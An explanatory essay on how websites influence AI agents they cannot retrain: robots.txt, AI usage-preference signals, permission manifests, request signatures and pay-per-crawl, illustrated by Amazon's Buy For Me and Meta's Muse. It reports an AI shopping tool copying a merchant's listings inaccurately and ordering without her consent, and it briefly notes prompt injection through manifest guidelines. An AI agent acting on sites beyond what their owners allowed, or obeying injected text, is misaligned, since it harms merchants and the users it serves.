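# Influencing AI agents you cannot retrain by changing their environment

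## What can be changed when the agent itself cannot

An AI agent is software that takes actions toward a goal on someone's behalf. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, now usually chooses those actions, such as which page to open, what to type into a form, or whether to buy. Much of this happens on websites and online services whose owners did not build the agent and cannot retrain it. They can change its environment, which is everything outside the model that affects what the agent does, including the pages it reads, the prices it is offered, the rules on access, and the law that binds the people who built or sent it. A lever is any feature of the environment that someone changes to influence what agents do. Site owners, AI companies and regulators disagree about which levers should be relied on most.

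The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes one such agent. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who owns the stationery shop Hitchcock Paper Co. in northern Virginia, noticed a flurry of orders from gibberish email addresses ending in buyforme.amazon. She does not sell on Amazon. Buy For Me, an AI tool that Amazon was testing, had copied her listings into Amazon's store and was placing orders with her on behalf of Amazon's customers. Some of the copies were wrong. One customer expected a stress ball the size of a softball, which the shop doesn't stock, and got the smaller one that it does. Customers wanted refunds from Burzio. When she called Amazon, a representative asked for her seller account number, which she didn't have, and suggested she open an account for $39 a month.

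Other merchants in her position found a few things they could do without changing the agent. Angie Chua, of Bobo Design Studio in California, emailed a support address, and Amazon took her products down. Merchants who use Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, said its system flagged Amazon's automated purchases as possible fraud.

### Who can change what

The developer, who builds the model or the agent, can retrain it. The operator, who runs it as a service, can change its harness without retraining the model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that connect the model to the world. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, states that differences in the design of these components change an agent's performance even when the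 model stays the same. The user sets the task and the budget and decides whether to give the agent a password. The site owner controls the pages, the prices, the order in which options appear and the conditions of entry. A regulator can impose duties and penalties on any of them.

In the stationery shop case, Amazon was the operator, an Amazon customer was the user, and Burzio was the site owner. She could therefore neither retrain the agent nor change its harness.

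Nine months later Amazon was the site owner trying to keep out an agent, Meta's Muse, which can complete purchases for its users. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant, then blocked it, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta had declined the request, and Amazon now shows Muse a pop-up window with a notice that it has no authorisation, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Shopify let the same agent in (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). In November retail sites were still split between accepting shopping agents and blocking them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

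### Crawlers, fetchers and browser agents

A crawler collects many pages automatically for a search index or for training data, while a user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page because somebody has just asked an AI assistant a question. OpenAI runs both under separate names. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) lists GPTBot, which gathers text for training; OAI-SearchBot, which serves a search engine; and ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when a user asks for it. The separate names let a site owner allow one and disallow another in robots.txt, a text file of requests that visitors obey voluntarily. Amazon had rules against all three by November 2025.

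A browser agent reads, clicks and types in a web browser, often inside the user's own account. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over one such agent, which is part of Perplexity's Comet browser and logs into customers' Amazon accounts. Another, Muse, runs on a machine in Meta's cloud and uses credentials the user supplies. Meta says the model never sees these credentials.

The difference matters to a shop because blocking a training crawler loses no sale that day, while blocking a browser agent may turn away a customer with an account and a full basket. Yet the two can look much alike from the server's side. Amazon's Buy For Me tool fits both categories, since it copied listings in bulk, as a crawler might, and then bought things, as a customer would.

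### Environment design

The general problem has had a mathematical statement since 2009, when Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, set it out. An "interested party" cares what an agent decides and cannot redesign the agent, perhaps because the agent is a person, or a robot with fixed hardware. The party can make limited changes to the agent's surroundings. The pieces are these:

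- *e* is the current environment.
- *x* is a decision, one of the set *X* open to the agent.
- *θ* stands for the agent's preferences and capabilities.
- *f* is the agent function. Given *θ* and *e*, it returns the decision that is best for the agent in that environment, or several decisions if they tie.
- *Δ* is a change to the environment, and *F*(*e*, *Δ*) is the environment that results. The party must pick *Δ* from an admissible set, which reflects what it can afford and is able to alter. Doing nothing is always in the set.
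- *G*(*x*, *Δ*) is what the party gets when it makes change *Δ* and the agent then decides *x*. Since *Δ* appears in it, *G* can count the cost of the change. A simple form is *G*(*x*, *Δ*) = *V*(*x*) − *C*(*Δ*), where *V* is the value of the decision to the party and *C* is the cost.

The party then solves:

choose an admissible *Δ* to maximise the minimum of *G*(*x*, *Δ*) over all *x* in *f*(*θ*, *F*(*e*, *Δ*)).

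The minimum is there because of ties. If two decisions are equally good for the agent, the party does not know which one the agent will take, so it plans for the one that is worse for the party. The party therefore has to make the decision it wants strictly better for the agent than the alternatives, even if only slightly.

In one of the paper's examples, a website owner rearranges parts of a page, within a template, so that visitors stay and contribute content. Environment design requires no contract between the two sides, and Burzio had none with Buy For Me. In principal-agent economics, by contrast, the principal offers terms and the agent accepts them.

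The function *G* also explains how two companies can respond to the same agent in opposite ways. Goswami expects retailers like Amazon to want control of human attention, which they can sell to advertisers. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue last year at $68 billion, around 10% of its total. An agent that goes straight to the product is worth less to a site that earns money from the ads shoppers see on the way.

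Zhang and colleagues make assumptions that a site owner in 2026 should treat with care: that the agent perceives everything relevant to its decision, that *f* is fixed and the party knows it, and that the agent does not try to influence later changes through its current behavior. An operator can change *f* overnight by replacing the model or teaching the agent to get around a new obstacle. The party does not have to know *θ* at the start, however. It can try a change, observe the agent's response, and discard every *θ* inconsistent with it.

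### One choice, several levers

Suppose an agent shopping at a stationery site can order in two ways. Option A is to go straight through the checkout. Option B is to fill in a slower form on which the buyer confirms the item's size. The agent values A at 5 and B at 3, so it takes A. The shop would prefer B, which saves it 4 in refunds each time.

| Lever | A is worth | B is worth | What the lever presupposes |
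|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 3 | |
| Inform: publish the share *p* of A orders that go wrong | 5(1 − *p*), below 3 once *p* > 0.4 | 3 | The agent reads the notice and trusts it |
| Pay *s* to whoever uses B | 5 | 3 + *s*, above 5 once *s* > 2 | The agent counts money |
| Charge *t* for A | 5 − *t*, below 3 once *t* > 2 | 3 | The agent counts costs, and the shop knows whom to bill |
| Remove A for agents | not available | 3 | The shop can tell agents from people |
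| Penalise A by law: fine *D*, imposed with probability *q* | 5 − *qD*, below 3 once *qD* > 2 | 3 | A person or company within reach stands behind the agent |

The information row assumes that a wrong item is worth nothing to the buyer, that B prevents the error, and that the agent had not already allowed for it. Even then, the agent switches only if more than four orders in ten go wrong. The agent also has reason to be wary of the notice, since the shop profits from B and would post it whether or not it was true. Strictly, this lever has no place in the 2009 model, because the agent in that model already perceives everything relevant and would learn nothing from a notice. A plain request ("please use the form") is weaker still, because it changes neither payoff and works only on an agent that gives the shop's wishes a weight of more than 2.

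Once the agent can leave, paying and charging are no longer the mirror images they appear to be in the table. If a rival shop is worth 4 to the agent, a charge of 2.10 sends it there, because A falls to 2.90 and B stays at 3. Removing A has the same result. A payment of 2.10 raises B to 5.10, which keeps the sale and still leaves the shop 1.90 better off than before. The shop also has to pay every agent that would have used the form anyway, so the total cost may be higher than it looks. A shop with few rivals can charge or refuse much more safely than one with many. Paying and charging both fail on an agent that doesn't count the money, such as one instructed to finish quickly at whatever price the page shows.

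Agents can be hard to identify in practice. Burzio could recognize Amazon's orders by their addresses, but Amazon complains that Muse shops without disclosing that it is an agent or whose agent it is. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, points out that sites also sometimes block agents after mistaking them for scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk.

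A legal fine of 20 is enough if the chance of paying it exceeds one in ten. An operator, developer or user pays the fine, not the software, so it changes what the agent does only if that person then changes the agent, instructs it differently, or has already told it to avoid legal trouble. The law therefore usually works through people who can change the agent, which the site owner cannot do.

The table has no row for nudges, which change how a page presents options without changing the options or their payoffs. An agent that only compared 5 with 3 would ignore a nudge. But agents built on language models respond strongly to nudges, according to experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), so *f* depends on more than payoffs.

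### Putting a sheet over the rug

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) brought the idea into AI safety. The paper addresses negative side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because its designers left something out of its model of the world. Its running example is a robot that must push a box to a given spot as fast as possible. The robot's model doesn't include the rug on the floor, so it pushes the box across the rug and dirties it.

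Saisubramanian and Zilberstein think that correcting the robot through human feedback is often impractical once it is in use. If the robot's representation of the room doesn't include the rug, it may be unable to learn from the feedback. A thorough revision means taking the robot out of service and retesting it, and an owner without the developer's knowledge would have to send it back to the manufacturer. If the rug covers the whole floor, changing the robot's route won't help.

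They therefore leave the robot (the "actor") alone and give the work to a "designer", typically the user, who has a finite list of modifications to the room. The actor plans the best way to do its task and shows the designer some sample runs. The designer estimates the penalty for side effects and picks the modification *ω* with the highest utility:

*U*(*ω*) = (penalty before *ω* − penalty after *ω*) − cost of *ω*.

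The actor then plans again in the altered room. If the change hinders the actor's task by more than an agreed amount, the designer undoes it and tries another. They repeat this until the penalty is tolerable, the list runs out, or none of the remaining changes would help enough to justify making them. This is close to the 2009 problem, except that the party's goal is to reduce harm and the actor is guaranteed to still be able to do its job.

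In one simulation, the designer had 24 modifications to choose from for a room laid out as a 15-by-15 grid. After watching at most five runs, the designer could choose one that avoided the side effect and left the robot's behaviour exactly as it was. A robot that dropped each action a human disapproved of did about as badly as one with no feedback, because it often substituted something equally harmful. In a second simulation, between 10 and 300 cars drove fast over potholes. Changes to the road cut the total harm substantially, whereas feedback would have needed someone to oversee every car. The benefit of changing the road grows with the number of cars. A fast pass over a shallow pothole carried a penalty of 2, and so did filling the hole, so the repair only breaks even for one pass. If 300 cars each cross once, the same repair avoids a total penalty of 600.

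The modification I've put in the heading, a protective sheet, deserves a place beside the levers in the table.

The robot takes the same route as before, and the rug stays clean. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that changing only features the actor's plan does not depend on leaves the actor's behaviour the same. Similarly, Burzio's staff could check each buyforme.amazon order against Amazon's listing before shipping it. This works without the agent having to read, trust or pay anything, but the shop must have seen enough of the agent's mistakes to know what to check, and it bears the whole cost.

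People seem willing to take on this kind of burden at home. In surveys with 180 valid responses each, 74% said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% said they would fit a self-driving car with a sensor that slows it at potholes. A shop may be less willing to do the same for somebody else's agent.

The method also depends on a cooperative actor. The robot has no interest in dirtying the rug, it shares its plans, and the side effects are not safety-critical. These conditions fit the case of the wrong stress ball quite well but fit the case of Amazon and Muse badly, because there the user wants the purchase that the site owner wants to stop, and Meta has declined to help.

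### Four views

There are four main views on how to handle such conflicts. Some people think published, machine-readable rules are enough, because responsible operators will build agents that read and follow them. Others doubt that voluntary compliance will work and want sites to identify agents, then charge them or refuse them entry. Defenders of browser agents hold that an agent has its user's rights of access. Their position gained support in August 2026, when a US appeals court vacated an injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent (Sheridan, Brooks et al., 2026). A fourth group would rely mainly on the law, applied to the developers, operators and users behind the agent.

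## The view that published, machine-readable rules are enough

The case for published rules rests on a guess that most operators would respect a site's wishes if they had a reliable way to learn them. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in detail in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*. They distinguish rule-breaking agents from compliant ones, which are open to following a site's policies while they work for a user. They suspect that many agents would comply if sites gave them policies to follow, because they see the problem on most of the web as ambiguity rather than malice.

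A site owner who can't state a policy has few good options. Many sites now block anything that looks automated, limit its requests or give it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. A tool that helps a blind person use a website then gets the same treatment as a program copying the whole catalog. Keys and logins for approved agents allow finer distinctions, but they take engineering that a small shop can't afford. A posted rule costs almost nothing and can still draw such distinctions. For example, it might let a travel assistant check which seats are available but require its user's approval before it pays for one.

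Operators also have a selfish reason to comply. In the stationery example, honoring the shop's request to use the slower form leaves the agent 2 worse off on that order. But an operator sends agents to the same shop repeatedly. Suppose future access to the shop is worth 100 to the operator. Ignoring the rule gains it 2 today, but if that carries more than a one-in-fifty chance of a permanent block, the operator does better to obey. Marro and colleagues argue, without these numbers, that supporting posted rules is a low-effort way to reduce the risk of blocks and CAPTCHAs.

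The argument only works if some sites are able to block agents. Marro and colleagues accept this. They call their own proposal "non-enforceable by design" and expect sites to add whatever enforcement they can against agents that break the rules. Published rules are therefore enough only for agents whose operators want to follow them, and the strength of the view depends on how many such agents there are.

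### How robots.txt works

The model for these proposals is robots.txt, which Martijn Koster defined in 1994. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. It keeps the original method and adds a precise grammar and instructions for handling errors and stored copies.

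A stationery shop might publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /account/
Allow: /account/help

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /wholesale/
```

The file has three groups. Each starts with one or more crawler names and continues with rules about paths, the part of a web address that comes after the site's name. A crawler that follows the standard does this:

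1. It looks for its own name, ignoring capitals. If several groups carry the name, it merges them.
2. If no group carries its name, it uses the group marked `*`. If there is no such group either, no rules apply.
3. It compares the page it wants with the rules in its group. The longest matching path wins, and Allow wins a tie. If nothing matches, it may fetch the page.

GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, uses the first group. The path `/` matches every page, so the shop is asking GPTBot to stay out of the whole site, although any crawler may always fetch robots.txt itself. OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User share the second group. The help page matches both rules in that group, and the Allow rule applies because its path is longer (13 characters rather than 9). These two may therefore read the help page but no other account pages. All other crawlers use the last group, where the shop asks them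 to keep out of the account pages and the wholesale list.

I put a common mistake in this file. The owner probably meant the wholesale rule to apply to everybody, but a crawler with its own group doesn't use the `*` group, so ChatGPT-User may open the wholesale list. The owner has also revealed where the list is, because anyone can read robots.txt. Koster and colleagues warn about this second problem and state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The shop needs a password to keep the list private. Crawlers may use a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a correction can take a day to work.

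The standard also covers failed requests for the file. If the server replies that the file doesn't exist (code 404) or that the crawler isn't allowed to read it (401 or 403), the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server fails (codes 500 to 599), the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the failure lasts a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using its last copy.

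If a site's firewall refuses every robot with a 403, a crawler that follows the standard may treat the site as having no rules, though the firewall will probably block its requests for pages too.

### How many sites block AI crawlers

That odd result led AnswerIndex to revise a published statistic in November 2026. Its *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) surveyed 10,000 of the most popular websites and at first reported that 25.2% of those with a determinable policy blocked GPTBot. Four days later, AnswerIndex restated the figure as 16.8%, using the same data.

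The first figure represented about 1,785 blocking sites out of 7,083. These included 715 sites that had refused requests for robots.txt, which AnswerIndex had counted as blocking every crawler. Without them, about 1,070 sites block GPTBot, or 16.8% of the remaining 6,368. Under a literal reading of the standard, the 715 sites count as open, which lowers the share to 15.1% of all 7,083.

The 16.8% figure is the best estimate of the share of owners with a readable file who have written a rule that keeps GPTBot out. The share of sites that GPTBot can't read may be closer to 25.2%, although a server that refused AnswerIndex's program might still admit OpenAI's. The correction lowered OAI-SearchBot's figure more, from 16.2% to 6.7%, because refusals had made up more than half of its original count.

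On the corrected figures, between 14.3% and 17.8% of sites block each training crawler in the survey, while no more than 9.8% block any one search crawler or user-triggered fetcher. Some owners make this distinction exactly. Fox News and CodePen each began blocking all eight training crawlers, and nothing else, in the six days before the survey.

### Stating a purpose

Those owners could separate training from search only because operators run differently named crawlers for the two. A robots.txt rule specifies crawlers by name and pages by path, so an owner can't use it to allow a page for one purpose but not another, let an agent read a form but not submit it, or set a price. Separate payment systems handle pricing, and several newer formats cover the rest.

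The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to standardize statements of purpose. By June the work seemed nearly complete, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). But a call for final agreement did not produce consensus, and by March 2026 the chairs were cutting back the contentious terms, according to a meeting summary from the IETF AIPREF Working Group.

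In the September 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three purposes:

- `train-ai` means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
- `ai-use` means giving content to such a model as input, where the user didn't provide it directly.
- `search` means selecting content and directing people to it, with a link to the original. Excerpts may help people judge whether a result is relevant, but AI summaries don't qualify.

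An owner can answer `y` or `n` to each. If the owner doesn't answer, the preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what a crawler should do in that case.

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes two ways to state AI usage preferences. A server can send them with each page, or the site owner can add a line to robots.txt such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y`. The Allow and Disallow lines then govern which pages a crawler may collect, and the Content-Usage line governs how those pages are used afterwards. If two Content-Usage lines for the same path conflict, the stricter one applies, whereas Allow beats Disallow in a tie. A new preference applies only once the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again, so it doesn't cover copies the crawler already has.

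The category that matters most for agents, `ai-use`, is also the least settled. The August version by Keller and Thomson had only training and search. The September version added `ai-use`, but left open whether a user who gives an assistant a link has provided the content "directly". If so, the preference wouldn't apply when someone pastes in a link to a product and asks whether it comes in blue. The September draft carries a notice that none of its contents reflect consensus. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* rated the effort "specification only" in August 2026, with no deployments beyond the authors' own demonstrations.

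On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared signal that covers only training, without waiting for the group. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* puts a purpose where robots.txt normally has a crawler's name. A site owner writes `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`, with the usual Allow and Disallow lines below it.

This workaround puts a new name in a familiar kind of line because Google's software for reading robots.txt drops any line it doesn't recognize, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. However, a `*` group never matches the new name, so a site that already asks every crawler to stay away still has to add a separate group to state the shared preference.

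In *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the four companies' announcements and found that none had said it was reading the signal yet. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. Anthropic had begun implementing it but had not given a date. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will support the signal "in the coming months" and keep its existing crawler controls.

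Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks this may not matter, because adoption by companies of this size could make the draft the standard in practice. She notes that the draft has no counterpart for search, although its backers include the two companies that run nearly all of web search.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has promoted a similar robots.txt line called Content-Signal, with yes-or-no settings for search, AI input and AI training. IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a draft on such preferences, was due to expire on April 4, 2026. Lumar doesn't think Content Signals is on track to become an internet standard.

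A site owner who wants to help agents, rather than restrict them, can publish llms.txt. Jeremy Howard proposed this file in September 2024 as a short guide to a site, with links to versions of its main pages that language models can read easily. It contains no permissions. AnswerIndex found it on 1,129 of the 10,000 sites it surveyed, only six more than in its previous survey six days earlier. That is a respectable number for a two-year-old proposal, but the survey did not measure how many agents read the file.

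### A permission manifest for a shop

None of these files can specify which buttons a browser agent may press. Marro and colleagues designed agent-permissions.json to do this. It is a permission manifest, a machine-readable file that specifies which actions a site allows agents to take. The file sits at a fixed location on the site, and a single page can override it by linking to its own version.

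A manifest can contain resource rules, action guidelines and links to APIs, which let programs use a service without clicking through its pages. Here is one for a shop that allows searches, limits how many an agent can make, and requires a person to confirm each purchase. The example leaves out the required metadata, which records the format version, author and date of last update.

```
{
  "resource_rules": [
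    { "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#search",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit": {
        "max_requests": 60, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#buy",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Show the buyer the item's size before ordering." }
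  ]
}
```

Each resource rule combines a verb (the type of action) with a selector (the part of the page). The first rule lets an agent submit the search form up to 60 times an hour. The second lets it click the buy button once a person has agreed.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a stress ball the size of a softball. The agent's software reads the manifest and runs a search. When the language model decides to buy, the software that controls the browser checks the rule before it clicks. It finds `human_in_the_loop` and asks the user whether to proceed. If the agent also follows the guideline, the user sees the actual size at this point and can cancel. This might have spared Sarah Burzio's customer the wrong stress ball.

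Resource rules are more reliable than action guidelines. Ordinary code can check a resource rule every time, so a forbidden click never reaches the page even if the model attempts it. An action guideline is a plain-language sentence in the model's prompt, and the model may not follow it. Marro and colleagues include guidelines because some policies, such as "Do not impersonate an administrator", don't correspond to any button. A malicious site could also use the guidelines field for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for, so they advise agent developers to treat the manifest as untrusted input.

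The API links are advisory too. Marro and colleagues prefer APIs to clicking because APIs are more reliable for the agent and easier for the site to monitor. But many sites don't have an API, so an agent may fall back on the ordinary pages. If our shop had an API for checking stock, a link to it in the manifest could save the agent most of its searches.

All the checking happens on the agent's side. "Enforceable" here means that the operator can enforce the rule on its own agent, but the shop still depends on the operator to do so. An agent can count its own searches to stay within the request limit, but it can't count other agents' searches. If 500 agents each stay within the limit, the shop can still receive 30,000 searches in an hour, so it needs its own limit to protect its server.

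Marro and colleagues published the format in January 2026, along with prototypes of a Python library that lets agents read and apply manifests and a tool that writes a manifest from instructions such as "don't let agents register an account". They hope that the makers of popular agent software will turn the checks on by default, so that ignoring a manifest would take a deliberate decision. I think this is the most promising part of the plan, because a few widely used libraries could apply manifests for many operators who have never thought about whether to follow them.

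The manifest suits sites that earn money by delivering goods or information, but Marro and colleagues say it is less appropriate for sites that depend on advertising. A manifest also would not settle the dispute between Amazon and Meta, because Meta already knows that Amazon wants Muse to stay away.

### Objections to the design

Site owners already face too many formats. Two proposals are even named ai.txt. Marro and colleagues describe a 2025 version with rules for actions such as training and summarizing, and IETF's *AI.TXT* proposes a file that also covers licensing and attribution. A shop that wants rules for training, search and purchases could easily end up maintaining three files.

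Marro and colleagues reply that most of the formats do different jobs, with AI Preferences covering what happens to content and a manifest covering what an agent does on the page. Where formats do compete, the big companies may settle the matter by choosing one, as Cooper expects for training. But companies can agree on a format and still interpret it differently. According to Rijo, Google will also treat the shared training signal as a request to keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. Microsoft will let publishers state separate preferences for training and for such answers. The same line can therefore reduce a publisher's visibility more at one company than at another.

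A second worry is that operators have little reason to read the files. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm ScalePost on more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from the four companies behind the signal made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt.

I don't think we can conclude much from the low share. It still amounts to 1.5 million requests for robots.txt, or up to 1,000 per property per day, and a crawler needs only one copy a day. The share is low mainly because the crawlers fetch so many other pages. Only measurements of what they fetch can show whether they then obey the rules.

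Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive makes a better objection, calling the new signal "window dressing" partly because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A site can disallow Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, and 17.8% of sites in AnswerIndex's survey do, a higher share than for any other crawler. But a site can't use robots.txt to stop a scraper that ignores it and sells what it collects. Bannister still thinks the signal has some value as one more control among many.

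Supporters can point to two pressures on operators besides the risk of being blocked: default settings in agent software and legal commitments. Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Cooper says commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. Meta hasn't committed to the new signal.

The last objection is that crawlers choose their own names under RFC 9309, and an owner can only write a rule for a name she has heard of. Burzio could not have written a rule naming Buy For Me before its orders arrived. The training signal and the manifest avoid this problem because they apply to anyone who trains a model or sends an agent, whatever it is called.

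Published rules don't help with a visitor that lies about its identity. A scraper that calls itself OAI-SearchBot gets whatever access a shop meant to give OpenAI's search engine, and one that presents itself as an ordinary browser looks like a customer. Supporters can fairly answer that the rules were never meant for dishonest visitors, but a shop that wants to welcome some agents and block others still needs evidence of identity that a visitor can't make up.

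## The view that sites must identify, charge or refuse agents

An operator that considers only its own costs has no reason to obey a posted rule unless the site can shut it out. Supporters of this view conclude that the server must check each visitor and send the page only to those the rule allows.

A gate also lets a site charge, since few companies will pay for pages they can take for free. Lohe (2026) reports in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that AI crawlers make from a hundred to tens of thousands of requests for every visitor they send to a site. If a visitor is worth 2 cents in advertising and a crawler sends one for every 1,000 requests, each request earns the site 0.002 cents. The lowest price in Rijo's *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (2026) is 0.1 cents, fifty times as much.

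Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, argue that gates have already created a market. They write for Cloudflare, which sells gates and began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025. They say that control over access made content scarce, which gave publishers the leverage to get better deals. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies. But their count starts in 2023, two years before the default changed, so the gates can't explain all of the agreements. Some AI companies may have been buying protection from copyright suits.

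### Names, addresses and signatures

A site that treats visitors differently has to tell them apart. The oldest method relies on the name a program declares in its User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each request. A program can give any name there. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that even an honest agent may need to call itself Chromium if it runs on that browser, so that pages display properly.

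Operators can also publish the ranges of internet addresses their programs use. A scraper can't easily fake its address, so an address is better evidence of identity than a name. However, many agents run on rented cloud machines. Those addresses belong to the cloud company, and little connects them to the business currently using them. An operator can buy its own range, but that is expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

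Web Bot Auth, the third method, uses cryptographic signatures and builds on RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests. On September 1, 2026, an IETF working group took up the draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, according to the document history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (IETF, 2026).

The operator first makes a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and publishes the other on its website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody can use it to make one. Suppose an agent now wants to look at a stress ball in our stationery shop. Its request might look like this, with the signature shortened and the operator's web address in words:

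```
GET /products/stress-ball
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="(the operator's web address)"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1735689600; expires=1735693200;
    keyid="poqkLGiy..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The agent lists what it is signing. Here that is `@authority`, meaning the shop's host name, and the operator's web address. The signature also covers the times and labels in the same line. The two times are in seconds and lie 3,600 apart, so the signature is good for an hour.
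2. The agent computes the signature with the private key and sends the request.
3. The shop's server, or a company such as Cloudflare standing in front of it, reads the operator's address and fetches the list of public keys from a fixed location there. It can keep a copy for later visits.
4. The server picks the key that matches `keyid` and checks the signature. It must look for the key under that operator's address. If it accepted any key it had ever seen, a scraper could sign with its own key and give OpenAI's address.
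5. The server applies the shop's policy for that operator.

After a successful check, the shop knows that whoever signed those parts of the request holds a private key matching one the operator published. Robots.txt provides no such evidence of identity. A scraper can still call itself OAI-SearchBot, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature.

The shop does not learn whether the agent is harmless or whether a user authorized the visit. Meunier and Major leave both questions to the site. They also accept that an operator can abandon its address and set up a new one, so banning signers does little against someone willing to start again. A list of approved signers works much better, because a newcomer can't join it by copying a name.

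The signature in the example doesn't cover which page the agent asked for, so anyone who got hold of it could use it for any page in the shop until the hour was up. The operator can prevent this by signing the path as well. A stolen key is a bigger problem, since the draft has no way to cancel one immediately. The operator can take the key off its list, but sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's sample.

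Operators also need a reason to sign their agents' requests. If Muse signed its requests, it would address Amazon's complaint that it shops without disclosing what it is, but Amazon could then block it more reliably. An operator gains only at sites that treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, perhaps by sparing them CAPTCHAs. Lower charges could also encourage signing. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, thinks sites may charge agents less when they explain their visits, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*.

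### From request to payment to page

In 1997, the engineers who built the web reserved a reply code for charging, 402 or "payment required". Sites hardly used it because card companies charged a fixed fee for each payment, as Visa explains in an article on research it commissioned into agent payments. With a fee of 30 cents, for example, a site would lose money selling a page for one cent.

Cloudflare revived the code in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which a site owner sets one price per request for the whole site and then chooses, for each crawler, whether to allow it free, charge it or block it. The sample reply in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* has a charge of one cent. At that price, a purchase goes like this:

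1. The crawler sends a signed request for a page.
2. Cloudflare replies with code 402 and the line `crawler-price: USD 0.01`. It doesn't send the page.
3. The crawler repeats the request and adds `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`, which means that it agrees to pay.
4. Cloudflare sends the page with code 200, the ordinary code for success, and the line `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`.
5. Cloudflare later adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site owner.

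A crawler can save a round trip by stating in its first request the most it will pay. If a page costs one cent and the crawler offers up to 5 cents, it gets the page at once and pays one cent. If the price were 8 cents, it would get a 402 reply and could decide whether to raise its offer. Copying a million pages at one cent each would cost $10,000.

Cloudflare needs the signature here to bill the right company. The crawler's operator also needs a Cloudflare account. If the operator doesn't have one, "charge" has the same effect as "block", except that the refusal includes a price.

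x402, a payment protocol named after the reply code, lets a buyer pay a seller without having an account there. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) explains that the server again replies with a price, and the buyer repeats its request with a signed authorization to pay. A company called a facilitator then checks the authorization and records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Nearly all the money moves in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

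Cloudflare is building a Monetization Gateway, based on x402, that would let its customers charge for data and software services as well as pages. Lohe's possible prices include a few cents for a web search and $0.001 plus $0.01 per megabyte for a file upload. The gateway entered a closed beta for eligible US buyers and sellers on September 30, 2026, according to Grigera Naón's *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026). The first sellers listed in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) charge for software services and include Stocktwits, a social network for investors.

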